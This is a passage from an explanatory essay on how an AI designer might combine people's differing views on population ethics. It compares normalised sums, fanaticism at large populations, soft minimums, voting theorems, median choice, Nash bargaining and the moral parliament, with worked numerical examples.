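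This is a problem for narrow methods, which rescale everyone's functions for each decision using only the options available. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prove that every narrow method can lead to circular choices. With only two options, normalised scores show which one a person prefers but not how strongly, so adding them amounts to a majority vote. If one person holds the total view, another the average view and a third geometrism, majority voting produces a cycle over A, A+ and B. The same cycle arose from following the more likely verdict when the three views were equally probable.

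Narrow methods also treat every decision as equally important to everyone. Suppose the choice is between A and a copy of A with one extra person at 8. Ann slightly prefers the copy, and a narrow method gives that preference as much weight as it would give her strong preference for B over A in a choice between those two.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer broad methods, which set the scale once for all the decisions the AI might face. This removes the circular choices, but someone must specify those decisions and their probabilities. They suggest using the probabilities that the decision-maker would assign before seeing any evidence, so that learning about the world doesn't change how the views compare. They admit that these methods are hard to use, since people often can't tell where an option lies among all possible options. They consider this acceptable because they want to define the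 correct choice and leave open how to find it, but an AI designer also needs a way to find it. In the example, whether D is on the designer's list determines whether A beats C, even in decisions where D is not available.

### Whether power and timing should matter

Wei Dai raised a similar problem with Armstrong's synthesis of H's preferences. Armstrong had tentatively used min–max, where the maximum was the result of the best policy for a given preference and the minimum was the result of the worst. Dai asked whether these were policies a human could realistically carry out or those of an agent with unlimited abilities. Armstrong at first said either would work.

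Dai replied that the choice between the unlimited and realistic ranges makes an enormous difference. An agent with unlimited abilities that wanted as much total happiness as possible would take over the universe and fill it with happiness. A human with the same preference might realistically get one eight-billionth of that, so the unlimited range is eight billion times as large. For a preference that gains little from extra resources, the unlimited range might be only 2 or 100 times as large as the realistic one. Min–max divides each preference by its range, so the choice of range can change the relative weights of the two preferences by a factor of tens of millions or more. The total view has far less influence per happy life if the AI uses the unlimited range.

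Armstrong withdrew his first answer and said he meant the best and worst that the people themselves could do. Dai objected that an AI would then infer different values from two people who differed only in how capable they were. The same problem arises when combining people's views. Suppose a president and a farmer both hold the total view, but the president can affect a hundred times as much welfare. Dividing by what each can achieve makes the farmer's view count a hundred times as much per unit of welfare.

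Armstrong answered that min–max is meant to measure how much difference it makes, as judged by a given preference, whether the person works for that preference or against it. The measure includes all the consequences, so the range is huge for someone about to program a powerful AI. This explains why ability affects the scale, but it doesn't justify giving the farmer more say than the president. A designer could remove the effect of ability by using the same set of outcomes for everyone, such as all those the AI could bring about. The total view would then have the very large range that Dai described.

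Armstrong and Dai also disagreed about when to normalise. Armstrong said the AI should do it once, at a specific time, and never again, because a later calculation would give different results. Dai thought people would almost certainly regret a scale fixed this way, which suggested to him that something was wrong with the idea.

Armstrong considers this unavoidable for any method based on differences in what people can still achieve. In his example, one preference depends almost entirely on what happens in the next day, and another depends on repeating the same action every day for ten years. If the AI normalises after two days, later events can barely affect how well the first preference is satisfied, so dividing by its small remaining range makes the remaining differences much larger. One could instead calculate the scale for an idealised moment in the past, but somebody would still have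 to choose that moment.

He also considered measuring how strongly people approve or disapprove of particular examples, which would make the scale independent of their abilities. But he objected that this wouldn't correct people's insensitivity to large numbers. Experiments by Caviola and colleagues support this objection, since participants gave almost the same ratings to a million people at 50 as to a billion.

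### Averaging the parameters instead

A designer might try to avoid the problem of scale by averaging the numbers that describe people's theories. Suppose everyone's view fits the formula:

value = n^α × w

Here n is the number of people and w is their average welfare. Ann's α is 1, which gives the total view, and Cara's is 0, which gives the average view. The mean α is 0.5, so the combined formula multiplies average welfare by the square root of the population. With n in billions, A scores 25.3, B 20.0, C 27.4 and D 9.5, so C ranks first. The raw sum of Ann's and Cara's functions ranked B first among A, B and C, but D first when all four were available.

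The difference arises because averaging α amounts to multiplying people's scores instead of adding them. For population A, √10 × 8 equals √(80 × 8), the square root of Ann's score times Cara's. This is also why the method needs no common scale. If we multiply Cara's scores by a thousand, every product grows by the same factor and the order doesn't change.

However, the combined function is no longer a weighted sum, so it can violate Harsanyi's third premise. For example, a lottery with a 60 per cent chance of D and a 40 per cent chance of A has an expected score of 212 for Ann, who gives B 200, and about 3.4 for Cara, who gives B 2, so they both prefer it to B. But with α at 0.5, the lottery's expected score is 15.8, compared with 20 for B, so an AI using the averaged parameter would overrule them both.

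The result also depends on how the designer writes the formula. Suppose the program records the square root of α instead of α. Ann's number is still 1 and Cara's is still 0, but their mean of 0.5 now corresponds to an α of 0.25. A then scores 14.2 and C scores 11.7, so A comes first. The method also requires everyone's view to fit the same formula, and n^α × w does not include Ben's critical level. Allanson and Robson's formula can represent Ben's view as well as Ann's and Cara's. However, they estimated that only about 15 per cent of participants were strictly between the average and total views, so an averaged parameter may describe a compromise that few people hold.

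Critical levels are simpler, because we get the same result whether we average Ann's and Ben's functions or their critical levels. Both give a critical level of 1.

But normalising Ann's and Ben's functions before averaging them removes this agreement. Over A, B, C and D, Ann's scores span 220 and Ben's span 1,790, because he thinks D is so bad. Min–max normalisation therefore gives Ann's view about eight times as much weight as Ben's. The combined critical level falls from 1 to about 0.22, and B comes first instead of C. Normalisation is useful when people's scores have no common unit, but Ann's and Ben's already share one. For them, it replaces a simple compromise with one that depends on which outcomes the AI considers.

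### Wishes for other people to suffer

Before adding people's functions, Armstrong would also remove or reduce some of their preferences. He told the Future of Life Institute that selfish preferences are easy to handle because they lead only to ordinary competition for resources. He thinks people shouldn't lose out because they care about others, so he would move their altruistic preferences into humanity's shared function and give their personal preferences some extra weight. Most views about population ethics would presumably go into the shared function too, and the AI would still have to combine them there.

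Anti-altruistic preferences, or wishes for other people to come to harm, are harder to handle. Armstrong would not count a wish to see someone lowered slowly into boiling acid. But many people enjoy a game partly because somebody else loses, and he thinks they would be very different people without any such enjoyment. He suggests keeping mild preferences of this kind and weakening the rest. He would also allow a wish to punish someone as a deterrent or for the victim's sake, but not for the sake of abstract justice. The line is difficult to draw because wanting higher status for oneself is hard to separate from wanting others to have lower status.

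Population ethics makes filtering harder still. The average view implies that adding a million people in slightly milder agony can improve a world where everyone is in agony. A filter based only on which outcomes people prefer might treat this as a wish for suffering and remove the view. But Cara doesn't want anyone to suffer, and she accepts this implication only because she wants higher average wellbeing. The filter therefore has to take people's reasons into account, and Armstrong's study of mental models is meant partly to make that possible.

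A filter for suffering could also miss some hostile preferences. Someone who hates a neighbouring people may want fewer of them to be born. People who never exist don't suffer, and on a person-affecting view they are not made worse off. The preference might look like an ordinary opinion about population size unless the AI noticed that it applied to only one group.

The order in which the AI filters and normalises matters too. Suppose nine-tenths of the range of someone's utility function comes from wanting rivals to suffer, and the remaining tenth comes from a view about population. If the AI normalises first and then removes the hostile part, the population view keeps a tenth of that person's influence. If it removes the hostile part before normalising, the population view gets all of that influence, which is ten times as much.

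## How large populations distort the average

In the raw sum of Ann's and Cara's scores, Ann got her way only because totals are bigger than averages. Putting both views on a common scale may fix this, but if the scale stays the same as populations grow, the total view eventually prevails again, even when hardly anyone holds it.

Greaves and Ord, in *Moral uncertainty about population axiology*, show this for one person who is unsure which theory is right. The person gives each theory a credence, or probability of being correct, and ranks outcomes by expected moral value, which is the sum of the theories' scores weighted by those credences. As the number of lives at stake grows, the ranking comes to match that of the total view or a critical-level view, however small the person's credence in those views, as long as it isn't zero.

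### How the total view takes over

Suppose N billion people have a welfare level of 8, and we add a billion people at 1. On the total view, this adds 1 to the value whatever N is. On the average view, it lowers the value by 7/(N + 1), which is about 0.64 when N is 10 but only 0.007 when N is 1,000. The loss on a variable-value view also shrinks towards zero as N grows, because the average barely changes and f has levelled off. On person-affecting views that count only people alive today, or only people who will exist whatever we choose, the addition makes no difference to the value at any N. So as N grows, the losses on the average and variable-value views shrink, while the gain on the total view stays the same.

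The scale determines how large the population must be before the total view's support for adding the newcomers outweighs the average view's opposition. If the two views get equal credence and we multiply the average view's scores by ten, adding the newcomers is worse when N is below 69 and better when it is above. Multiplying by ten million instead makes this threshold about a million times larger but doesn't remove it. The argument assumes only that we can compare the theories' scores somehow, and that the scale doesn't change with the size of the population.

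Under a mixture of the total and average views, adding people with below-average lives tends to be bad when the population is small and good when it is large. The philosopher Thomas Hurka found the opposite intuitive, and variable-value views are meant to capture his intuition.

In the other two cases that Greaves and Ord study, extinction and settling other planets, the total view's stake grows without limit while the stakes of the views that disagree stay bounded. Suppose everyone alive could give up 0.1 per cent of their lifetime welfare to lower the chance of imminent extinction by one in 100,000. If humanity would otherwise last a million years, with 7 billion people per century, the expected gain is 700 million lives, and the welfare given up is equivalent to 7 million lives. The total view favours the sacrifice 99 times as strongly as a person-affecting view opposes it. Someone should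 therefore accept the sacrifice even if their credence in the total view is only a little over 1 per cent of their credence in the person-affecting view. For settling 100,000 planets, the ratio is 100 million. Both calculations use a scale on which the two views agree about the value of helping a person who already exists.

Critical-level views, however, can overrule theories that favour expansion. As with Ann's and Ben's views, credence in several critical-level views has the same effect as credence in a single view with their average critical level. For example, 40 per cent credence in the total view and 10 per cent in a view with critical level c are equivalent to 50 per cent in a view with critical level c/5. If the additional lives are below the average level, a larger population counts as a larger loss.

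Any other theory could offset this effect only if the value it assigned in the opposite direction also grew without limit. Greaves and Ord doubt that any serious theory does this, though they can construct one by reversing the sign of every value in the total view. They also exclude theories with incomplete or circular rankings, so their result doesn't cover the critical range view.

### From credences to shares of people

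Greaves and Ord mention in a footnote that the same approach could apply to a group whose members disagree. The arithmetic is the same because a view held by 1 per cent of people gets the same weight in the average as a theory with 1 per cent credence gets in the expected value.

As an illustration, suppose 1 per cent of people hold the total view and 99 per cent hold the average view. We choose the scale so that both views give the same value to raising the welfare of ten billion people by one point. With N in billions, this raises the total view's score by 10 and average welfare by 1, so we multiply the average view's scores by ten. Population A, ten billion people at 8, then scores 80 on both views. N billion people at 1 score N on the total view and 10 on the average view. The combined scores are:

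A: 0.01 × 80 + 0.99 × 80 = 80

N billion people at 1: 0.01 × N + 0.99 × 10 = 0.01N + 9.9

The larger population wins once N passes 7,010, which is about 7 trillion people. For other shares, the threshold is:

| Share holding the total view | The larger population wins above |
|---|---|
| 50% | 150 billion |
| 10% | 710 billion |
| 1% | 7.01 trillion |
| 0.1% | 70 trillion |
| One person in 8 billion | 560 billion billion |

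Some of these numbers are plausible. The million-year future in the extinction example contains 70 trillion people, so the views of 1 per cent of the public could easily decide a choice about that future.

Suppose we use min–max normalisation over these two options alone. Each view gives 1 to the option it prefers and 0 to the other, so A wins by 0.99 to 0.01. The margin is the same for every N above 80, where the two views start to disagree. The 1 per cent of people who decided the outcome on the fixed scale now have little influence.

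The minority's power is harder to justify when averaging different people's views than when averaging one person's credences. Someone who is 1 per cent confident in the total view may want to hedge, as people insure their homes against unlikely fires. But the 99 per cent of people who hold the average view may have no such doubt. An AI that creates the 7 trillion overrules them, and they get nothing from the hedge.

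A person can also give almost no credence to a theory they find absurd, but an average of views has to include anyone who holds it. Suppose that nine-tenths of the 1 per cent hold the total view, and the remaining tenth, one person in a thousand overall, hold a critical-level view with c at 20. The average critical level among the 1 per cent is then 2, so every life at 1 counts as a loss and the decision is reversed, with A winning for every N.

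Armstrong has also objected to the idea that the total view wins by default at large numbers. He points out that a view that multiplies the total by the number of people again would overtake the total view in the same way. On the scale used here, one person with that view would outweigh 80 million holders of the total view once there were more than 800 million billion people at 1. Armstrong also considers the total view's advantage illusory because dividing all its scores by an enormous number leaves the view itself unchanged. That goes a little too far, since on any fixed scale the total view would still dominate, only at a larger population. But he is right that the total view doesn't determine which scale to use.

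### Capping the scores

An obvious remedy is to limit how large anyone's score can get. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, considers this for a person who is unsure which moral theory is right. He argues that we can't just assume every plausible theory has bounded scores, because on the total view each additional happy life adds as much as the last, so a bounded version is a different theory.

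One could instead leave the theories unchanged and pass their scores through a function that levels off. Baker uses 100 × tanh(x/100), which stays close to x for small scores but never exceeds 100. In the example, this caps the total view's preference for the larger population at about 34 points, while the average view prefers A by about 56. A now wins for every N unless more than 63 per cent of people hold the total view.

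Baker mainly worries that a cap hides real differences in what is at stake. In his example, one theory with 49 per cent credence favours an option by 100,000, and another with 51 per cent favours the alternative by 10,000. The cap reduces both differences to 100, so the slightly more probable theory wins. He adds that someone who takes moral uncertainty seriously should also be unsure whether to be this cautious and where to set the cap.

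A cap can even make the AI reject an option that everyone prefers. Suppose everyone holds the total view, and the AI can either create a trillion people at 1 for certain or take a gamble with an even chance of creating ten trillion such people or nobody. The gamble has an expected total of 5,000, compared with 1,000 for the certain option, so everyone prefers it. With the cap, the gamble scores 50 and the certain option scores 100, so the AI rejects the gamble. Many people would be glad that it did, but their own utility functions should already include any dislike of such gambles.

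### Normalising by variance

Range normalisation (also called min–max) doesn't work for a view with no best outcome, which is one reason Ord and his co-authors prefer variance normalisation. Greaves and Ord report, without giving details, that it makes a takeover harder but doesn't always prevent one.

Suppose the list of outcomes that sets the scale contains ten billion people at 8 (A), ten billion at 4 and a vast population at 1. The first two are equally likely, and the vast population has a small probability q. If the vast population is large enough, it accounts for nearly all the variation in the total view's scores, so the normalised gap between it and A is about 1/√q on that view. The gap on the average view is about 3.5. If 1 per cent of people hold the total view, the vast population ranks above A only if q is below about one in 120,000. Making that population even larger doesn't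 change this threshold, so whether the minority prevails depends on the designer's estimate of how often such a population might be possible.

Baker concludes that normalisation avoids the takeover only by making the decision insensitive to the stakes. This is a serious objection when one person is weighing theories, since the size of the stakes was the reason for using expected value. It is weaker when different people hold the views, because a designer may want everyone to have equal influence regardless of how much is at stake on their view. But the 1 per cent could reasonably object that the method treats a slight gain and an astronomical one alike.

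### Giving up expected value, or accepting the result

Another option is to stop maximising expected value and, for example, follow whichever theory has the most credence. Greaves and Ord object that a person whose favourite theory has only 10 per cent credence might then choose an option they are 90 per cent sure is much worse. For a group, this approach would mean following the most common view, which also depends on how the designer divides up the views. Total-view supporters might belong to the largest group if everyone who adds up welfare is counted as holding one view, but to a small group if each critical level counts as a separate view.

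Ignoring very small credences has the same difficulty, and Baker lists others. For example, a rule that ignores tiny probabilities can treat a gamble that almost certainly pays a penny, but has a tiny chance of doom, as if it were just a penny. He also considers excluding theories that we know to be false, but he doesn't think we know this about the total view. When the average is taken over people, excluding even one per cent of eight billion means ignoring the views of 80 million people.

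Much of the debate about expected value concerns improbable outcomes. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* (2020) compares saving one life for certain with a tiny chance of creating trillions of blissful lives, and defends preferring the tiny chance if the possible outcome is good enough. Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* treats such preferences as an apparent counterexample to expected value theory. In the example of the 1 per cent, however, the AI can create either population for certain, so a designer could reject Wilkinson's view and still face the same result. Harsanyi's theorem also supports adding people's scores, and it doesn't rely on anyone's credence in a moral theory. Avoiding a weighted sum therefore means giving up one of his premises.

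*Expected value theory is fanatical, but that's a good thing* points out that the average view, like the total view, allows outcomes to be unboundedly good. If the shares are reversed, so that 99 per cent hold the total view and 1 per cent hold the average view, a world containing one person at a welfare level of just over 800, on the same scale as before, beats A. The total view's advantage in practice depends on it being easier to create more people than to make each person enormously better off, which may not be true for an AI that can redesign minds.

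Greaves and Ord suggest that the right response depends on the case. They think an honest enquirer should probably give the total and critical-level views at least 1 per cent credence, and that reducing extinction risk because of that credence is like buying insurance. But expected moral value also implies a version of the repugnant conclusion. For any excellent world, some population of lives barely above the person's average critical level ranks higher, however little credence the person gives to critical-level views. They think rejecting the method is much more reasonable in this case, though they would prefer to modify it only for extreme cases.

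This advice is sensible for a person choosing between ordinary policies, but less reassuring for a powerful AI that searches for the options with the highest scores. If larger populations keep raising the combined score, the AI will look for the largest population it can create and reach extreme cases that human policymakers never face.

### When small changes in weights matter

Strong optimisation also matters for Armstrong's claim that 45/55 and 50/50 mixtures of the total and average views would lead to very different futures of similar quality. He told the Future of Life Institute that each future would be very bad by the standards of the other mixture.

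Whether he is right depends on the options. Suppose the AI can choose any population up to 200 billion, and welfare falls steadily from 10 for a tiny population to 0 at the maximum. With min–max scaling over these options, the best choices are:

| Weight on total view | Population | Welfare level |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 69 billion | 6.5 |
| 50% | 75 billion | 6.25 |
| 55% | 80 billion | 6.0 |

Here the futures are similar in both size and quality, so Armstrong's conclusion holds even though his prediction of very different outcomes does not. But if the only options are the original four populations, A and D tie at 50/50 under min–max scaling. The AI chooses A if the total view's weight is 45 per cent, and D if it is 55 per cent. A contains ten billion excellent lives and D contains a trillion lives barely worth living, so few people would describe the two futures as similar in quality.

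The mixtures differ less than Armstrong suggests. When each view's scores run from 0 to 1, moving five percentage points of weight changes any outcome's combined score by at most 0.05. If the AI optimises the 45/55 mixture, the result therefore scores at most 0.1 below the best possible on the 50/50 mixture. In the second example nothing is lost, because A and D score equally on the 50/50 mixture. The danger is that a person may see D as a disaster when neither view's score reflects this. Armstrong would presumably reply that people have many other preferences, which neither mixture includes.

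### Sums and soft minimums

The commenter who answered Armstrong's example of H with a thousand weak preferences gave a second reason to expect an AI that maximises a sum to make extreme choices. If the value of each term rises in proportion to the resources put into it, or faster, the AI maximises the sum by putting everything into the term with the best return, apart from token amounts for terms that are easily satisfied. In the commenter's example, the AI satisfies a slight preference against wiping out all beetles by keeping a few in a little box, and turns 99.99 per cent of resources into something like paperclips. The commenter suspected that adding up bounded utility functions written by every technically literate person would also fail to produce anything like human values.

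The mathematics is right, but a term with 55 per cent of the weight gets all the resources only if returns don't diminish. If satisfaction rises with the square root of resources, that term gets about 60 per cent. Returns don't diminish this way under the total view, so the commenter's worry is especially relevant to population ethics. Unlike the preference about beetles, the average view can't be satisfied in a small area set aside for it, because a few blissful people on one planet hardly raise the average if a trillion others have drab lives. If the total view dominates the sum, people who hold the average view would therefore not get even a token concession.

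Armstrong accepted the objection and suggested using a soft minimum instead, which depends mostly on the views that are doing worst. For two views with scores u₁ and u₂ and weights w₁ and w₂, a common formula is:

soft minimum = −(1/k) × ln(w₁ × e^(−k × u₁) + w₂ × e^(−k × u₂))

The number k controls how closely it approaches the strict minimum. With k set to 10 and the min–max scores for the four populations, C wins whether the total view's weight is 45, 50 or 55 per cent. C scores 0.32 on the total view and 0.61 on the average view, while A and D each score 0 on one of them. The small changes in weight that switched the winner between A and D under the sum no longer affect the result.

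But a soft minimum can also give a small minority a lot of power. If 1 per cent of people hold the total view and 99 per cent the average view, A wins by a wide margin under a sum. C still wins under the soft minimum, which lowers average welfare from 8 to 5 to spare the minority its worst outcome. At this setting, any minority share above about 0.23 per cent moves the choice from A to C. A smaller k would reduce the minority's power but make the method behave more like a sum, so the designer has to decide how much to protect small groups.

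The soft minimum also conflicts with Harsanyi's third premise. Suppose the two views have equal weight, and the AI can either toss a coin between A and D or choose an outcome that scores 0.4 on both views. Everyone prefers the coin toss because it gives them an expected score of 0.5. But A and D each have a soft minimum of only about 0.07, so an AI that maximises the expected soft minimum chooses the outcome that scores 0.4.

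## Voting, bargaining and dividing resources instead of averaging

Sums and soft minimums both need everyone's scores on a common scale, and many of the difficulties so far come from choosing that scale. Voting and bargaining don't need one. An AI could apply either to people's views on population ethics, or it could give each view a share of the world's resources.

### Majority voting on outcomes

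A majority vote requires only each person's ranking. The AI compares outcomes two at a time and ranks one above the other if more people prefer it. This can fail, as the populations from the mere addition paradox illustrate. A contains ten billion people at 8, A+ adds ninety billion people at 1, and B contains a hundred billion people at 2. Ann holds the total view and Cara holds the average view. Eli ranks populations by how well the best-off people live and uses the total to break ties.

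| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | B | A+ | A |
| Cara | A | B | A+ |
| Eli | A+ | A | B |

All three voters have consistent preferences, but majority voting combines them into a cycle. Ann and Eli prefer A+ to A, Cara and Eli prefer A to B, and Ann and Cara prefer B to A+. This is the same cycle as in Dan's preferences. With any number of voters divided among these three rankings, the cycle appears whenever each ranking has less than half of the votes.

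An AI that has to act will break the cycle somewhere. Suppose it holds a vote between two of the populations, then a vote between the winner and the third. The designer who sets the order of the votes then determines the result. If the first vote is between A and B, A+ wins overall. If it is between A+ and A, B wins, and if it is between B and A+, A wins.

The AI could instead award points, with two for a first place and one for a second. All three populations then get three points. But the AI might also list a slightly worse copy of B, with everyone at 1.99, and award three points for a first place, two for a second and one for a third. B then gets six points, A five, A+ four and the copy three. B wins because the AI listed an option that nobody would choose. Adding a slightly worse copy of A instead would have made A win, and the same is true of A+.

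The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that every rule of this kind has some such fault. His theorem covers rules that turn the rankings of two or more people, over three or more outcomes, into one collective ranking. The rule must accept any combination of consistent rankings, and its result must also be consistent, although ties are allowed. No such rule satisfies all of these conditions:

- Unanimity: if everyone prefers X to Y, the collective ranking puts X above Y.
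- Independence: the collective ranking of X and Y depends only on how each person ranks X and Y.
- Non-dictatorship: nobody's preferences always prevail regardless of what everyone else thinks.

Majority voting meets the three conditions but doesn't always produce a consistent ranking. Awarding points always produces one, but it violates independence, because the comparison of A with B depends on where people rank other populations.

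Averaging doesn't escape the theorem just because people's scores contain more information than their rankings. Amartya Sen later showed that knowing the size of the gaps between each person's scores doesn't help if we can't compare one person's gaps with another's. A weighted sum escapes only because somebody has chosen a common scale. When that scale came from the list of available outcomes, adding D to the list reversed the order of A and C, which is much the same fault as the copy of B caused.

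### Majority voting on principles

A designer might prefer to ask people about general principles and let the AI work out what follows. Suppose the same three voters consider three claims about the same populations:

| Voter | A+ is no worse than A | B is better than A+ | B is not better than A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cara | No | Yes | Yes |
| Eli | Yes | No | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes |

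A majority accepts each of the three claims, but no voter accepts all three. The first two claims imply that B is better than A, which contradicts the third, so the AI would be working from inconsistent claims.

The same thing can happen with Arrhenius's five conditions. Hardly anyone rejects Egalitarian Dominance, so suppose everyone accepts it. Suppose also that the public splits into four equal groups, each rejecting a different one of the other four conditions, as the total view, the average view, geometrism and Knutsson's view do. Each of these four conditions still has 75 per cent support, so an AI that adopted every principle with a two-thirds majority would adopt all five, even though no ranking can satisfy them all.

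A higher threshold would prevent this. If more than 80 per cent of people accepted each of the five conditions, fewer than 20 per cent would reject each one, so the rejecters together couldn't include everybody. Somebody would then have to accept all five, which no consistent person can do. So at least one condition must fall short of the threshold. But the AI may then have too few principles to rank A against D.

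In 2002 the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit studied votes on connected questions, such as whether each of two claims is true and whether both are. They proved that no procedure can always give a complete and consistent set of collective answers while meeting three conditions. The procedure must accept any consistent set of answers from each person, count everyone equally, and decide each question by the same rule, using only people's answers to that question.

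The easiest requirement to give up is that the AI decide every question separately. It could hold votes on some questions and deduce the answers to the rest. If it starts with the first two claims in the table, it concludes that B is better than A, against the wishes of Cara and Eli. If it starts with the first and third, it concludes that B is not better than A+, against the wishes of Ann and Cara. The designer's choice of starting claims would matter a great deal, since many of the participants studied by Caviola and colleagues answered general questions and concrete cases differently.

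### A vote on the method itself

A contributor to an online forum proposed settling the dispute between total and average welfare through people's meta-preferences. Each person scores every method from 0, if it completely violates their preferences, to 1, if it captures them perfectly. Each person also gets a number for how much the question matters to them, from 0 for someone who has no view to 1 for someone whose whole purpose in life is to promote average utilitarianism. For each method, the AI multiplies each person's two numbers and adds up the results.

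Suppose the total view wins by 70 per cent to 30. The contributor asks whether the AI should always follow it, or follow it 70 per cent of the time and the average view at random intervals for the rest. The proposed answer is to vote on this too, and to settle any further problems the same way.

This is a weighted sum with a fixed scale, so it has the same problems. If the AI relies on what people report, anyone who wants more influence has a reason to exaggerate how much the question matters to them. The second vote also needs a counting rule, and voting on that rule needs another, so somebody eventually has to choose a rule without a vote. Taking turns suits population ethics badly because if the AI creates a trillion people while following the total view, it can't undo this when the average view's turn comes.

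One commenter defended the proposal by arguing that population ethics has no objectively correct answer. On this view, total and average utilitarianism are serious personal ideals that nobody is obliged to share, so a democratic compromise is a reasonable way to make collective decisions. The commenter also listed some minimum principles about what people owe to those they create. For example, it is objectionable to create minds that regret existing, or to put new minds in poor circumstances when better ones were easily available. A majority that voted for total welfare might violate these principles.

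Other commenters rejected the assumption that there is no correct answer. If there are moral facts, anyone who disagrees with them is mistaken, even if they are in the majority. A vote would then be useful only as evidence about those facts, and its value would depend on how reliable the voters are.

### Choosing the median

Arrow's theorem applies to rules that must handle every possible combination of rankings, but real disagreements may be more orderly. Suppose five people all accept a critical-level view and disagree only about the critical level, c, favouring 0, 0, 1, 2 and 6. The median is 1 and the mean is 1.8.

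People's preferences about c are single-peaked if each person has a favourite level and likes other levels less the further they are from it in either direction. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that no level can then beat the median favourite in a majority vote. If somebody proposes a level above the median, everyone whose favourite is the median or lower votes against it, and they make up at least half of the voters. The same reasoning applies to levels below the median, so majority voting can't produce a cycle in which every level loses to some other level.

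The median also resists exaggeration. If the person who favours 6 claims to favour 60, the mean rises from 1.8 to 12.6. Among the four populations from the opening comparison, this changes the AI's choice from C, thirty billion people at 5, to A. The median stays at 1, so the AI still chooses C. This person can move the median only by claiming a level below 1, which would make the result worse for them.

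The median also has the advantage that, unlike averaged parameters, it doesn't depend on whether the program records the population exponent α or its square root. Taking square roots doesn't change the order of the numbers, so the same person is in the middle either way.

These advantages depend on people having single-peaked preferences about what the AI will do. As c rises, the AI's choice moves from D, a trillion people at 0.3, through B and C to A. Ann prefers D to C and C to A. Ben, whose critical level is 2, prefers C to A and A to D. Suppose Fay thinks that humanity should either stay small and flourish or become as numerous as it can, so she prefers A to D and D to C. Her preferences are not single-peaked, because she prefers both extremes to C, which lies between them. Majority preferences then form a cycle again, because Ann and Fay prefer D to C, Ann and Ben prefer C to A, and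 Ben and Fay prefer A to D.

With a second parameter, there is usually no combination of values that beats all the others in a majority vote, even when everyone has a single favourite point. The AI could take the median of each parameter separately, but the result may be a combination that nobody holds. It may also depend on whether we include people for whom a parameter makes no difference. In Allanson and Robson's estimates, 63 per cent of the 79 participants had β at 1, so the median β is 1, as on the total view. The median critical level is above zero if all 79 are included, but exactly zero if we leave out the people with β at 0, for whom critical levels make no difference.

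Finally, using the median can mean ignoring a very large minority. If 51 per cent of people favour c = 0 and 49 per cent favour c = 5, the median is 0 and the AI chooses D. In the view of the 49 per cent, D has a value of −4,700, compared with 30 for A.

### Bargaining and the disagreement point

Bargaining takes account of how strongly each person prefers one outcome to another, but still needs no common scale. The standard solution comes from the mathematician John Nash. It starts from a disagreement point, which is what each side gets if the talks fail, and selects the option with the largest product of gains over that point:

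Nash product = (u₁ − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂ − d₂)^p₂ × …

Here uᵢ is person i's score for an option, dᵢ is their score if there is no agreement, and pᵢ is their share of the bargaining power. The solution excludes any option that leaves someone worse off than having no agreement would. As with averaging α, rescaling one person's scores doesn't affect the choice.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, apply this to one person who is unsure which moral theory is right, using the person's credence in each theory as its power. For a group, each view's power could be the share of people who hold it. Recording one view under two names, with half the share each, leaves the product unchanged. This is an advantage over following the most common view, because the split can change which view is most common.

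The choice of disagreement point is harder. Suppose Ann and Cara have equal power and are bargaining over populations A, B, C and D. Ann's scores are 80, 200, 150 and 300, and Cara's are 8, 2, 5 and 0.3. The table shows the result for three disagreement points, first if they must agree on a single population and then if they may also agree on a lottery.

| If they don't agree | Ann's score | Cara's score | Best single population | Best lottery |
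|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each gets their worst outcome | 80 | 0.3 | C | 50% A, 50% D |
| The world stays at ten billion people at 5 | 50 | 5 | A | 87% A, 13% D |
| A coin toss picks one person's favourite | 190 | 4.15 | None that both accept | 50% A, 50% D |

Ann does much worse in the second row because Cara is fairly content with the world as it is, so she has less reason to make concessions. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt discuss all three kinds of disagreement point and don't find any of them uniquely compelling.

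Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also warn that options nobody wants can affect the result. In their example, a grant-maker receives four applications, one of which proposes injecting rats with randomly chosen chemicals. That proposal shouldn't influence his choice among the other three. For an example in population ethics, suppose the AI could also create ten billion people at −8, which Ann and Cara both rank last. If this option sets their worst scores, the best single population changes from C to D. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt see this problem as a reason to set the disagreement point using only options that can't be improved for one side without making the other side worse off.

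When two people disagree about whether the future should be A or D, Nash's solution can be a coin toss between the two futures. This may seem a strange compromise, since the two people might hope for something in between. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt raise this objection using the example of a donor torn between fighting poverty and helping animals. Many people in this position want to divide the money. When value rises in proportion to spending, an even split can be a Nash solution, but a coin toss for the whole sum is equally good by the same standard. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who like to divide their donations would be just as happy with the coin toss.

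Another difficulty is that the outcome of bargaining can depend on whether decisions are treated separately or together. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine Jenny, who can either kill one person or let two die, and can give a million dollars either to homeless people or to reducing the risk of extinction. She is evenly split between total utilitarianism and common-sense morality. Utilitarianism slightly favours killing the one person and strongly favours reducing the risk of extinction. Common-sense morality slightly favours giving to the homeless and strongly opposes the killing. Under Nash's solution, Jenny tosses a coin for each choice if she treats them as separate problems. If she treats them as one problem, she lets the two people die and spends the money on extinction risk, following each theory on the choice where its preference is stronger.

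An AI that bargained over population separately from other issues would therefore miss deals in which people who care little about population give way on it in return for something else. Bargaining over everything at once would allow those deals, but nobody can list all the choices an AI will face over the coming centuries.

Nash's solution gives some protection against vast populations. Adding scores on a fixed scale let the 1 per cent of people who held the total view impose a vast population on the rest. If the disagreement point is each side's worst option, Nash's solution gives that population a 1 per cent chance, however large it is. But if a failure to agree would be a catastrophe for the 99 per cent and hardly matter to the 1 per cent, the 99 per cent have a weak bargaining position and may have to concede almost everything.

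In 2019, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded that bargaining was worse than at least one way of adding up normalised scores. In the published version of *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, they leave open which approach is better.

### The moral parliament

Bargaining can also be part of a voting procedure. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) develops an idea that the philosopher Nick Bostrom first suggested in 2006. A person who is unsure about ethics imagines a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to the person's credence in it. For a group, each view could have delegates in proportion to the number of people who hold it. The delegates propose new options and make deals, such as trading votes. Each delegate then votes for one option, and a lottery picks the winner, with each option's chance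 equal to its share of the votes.

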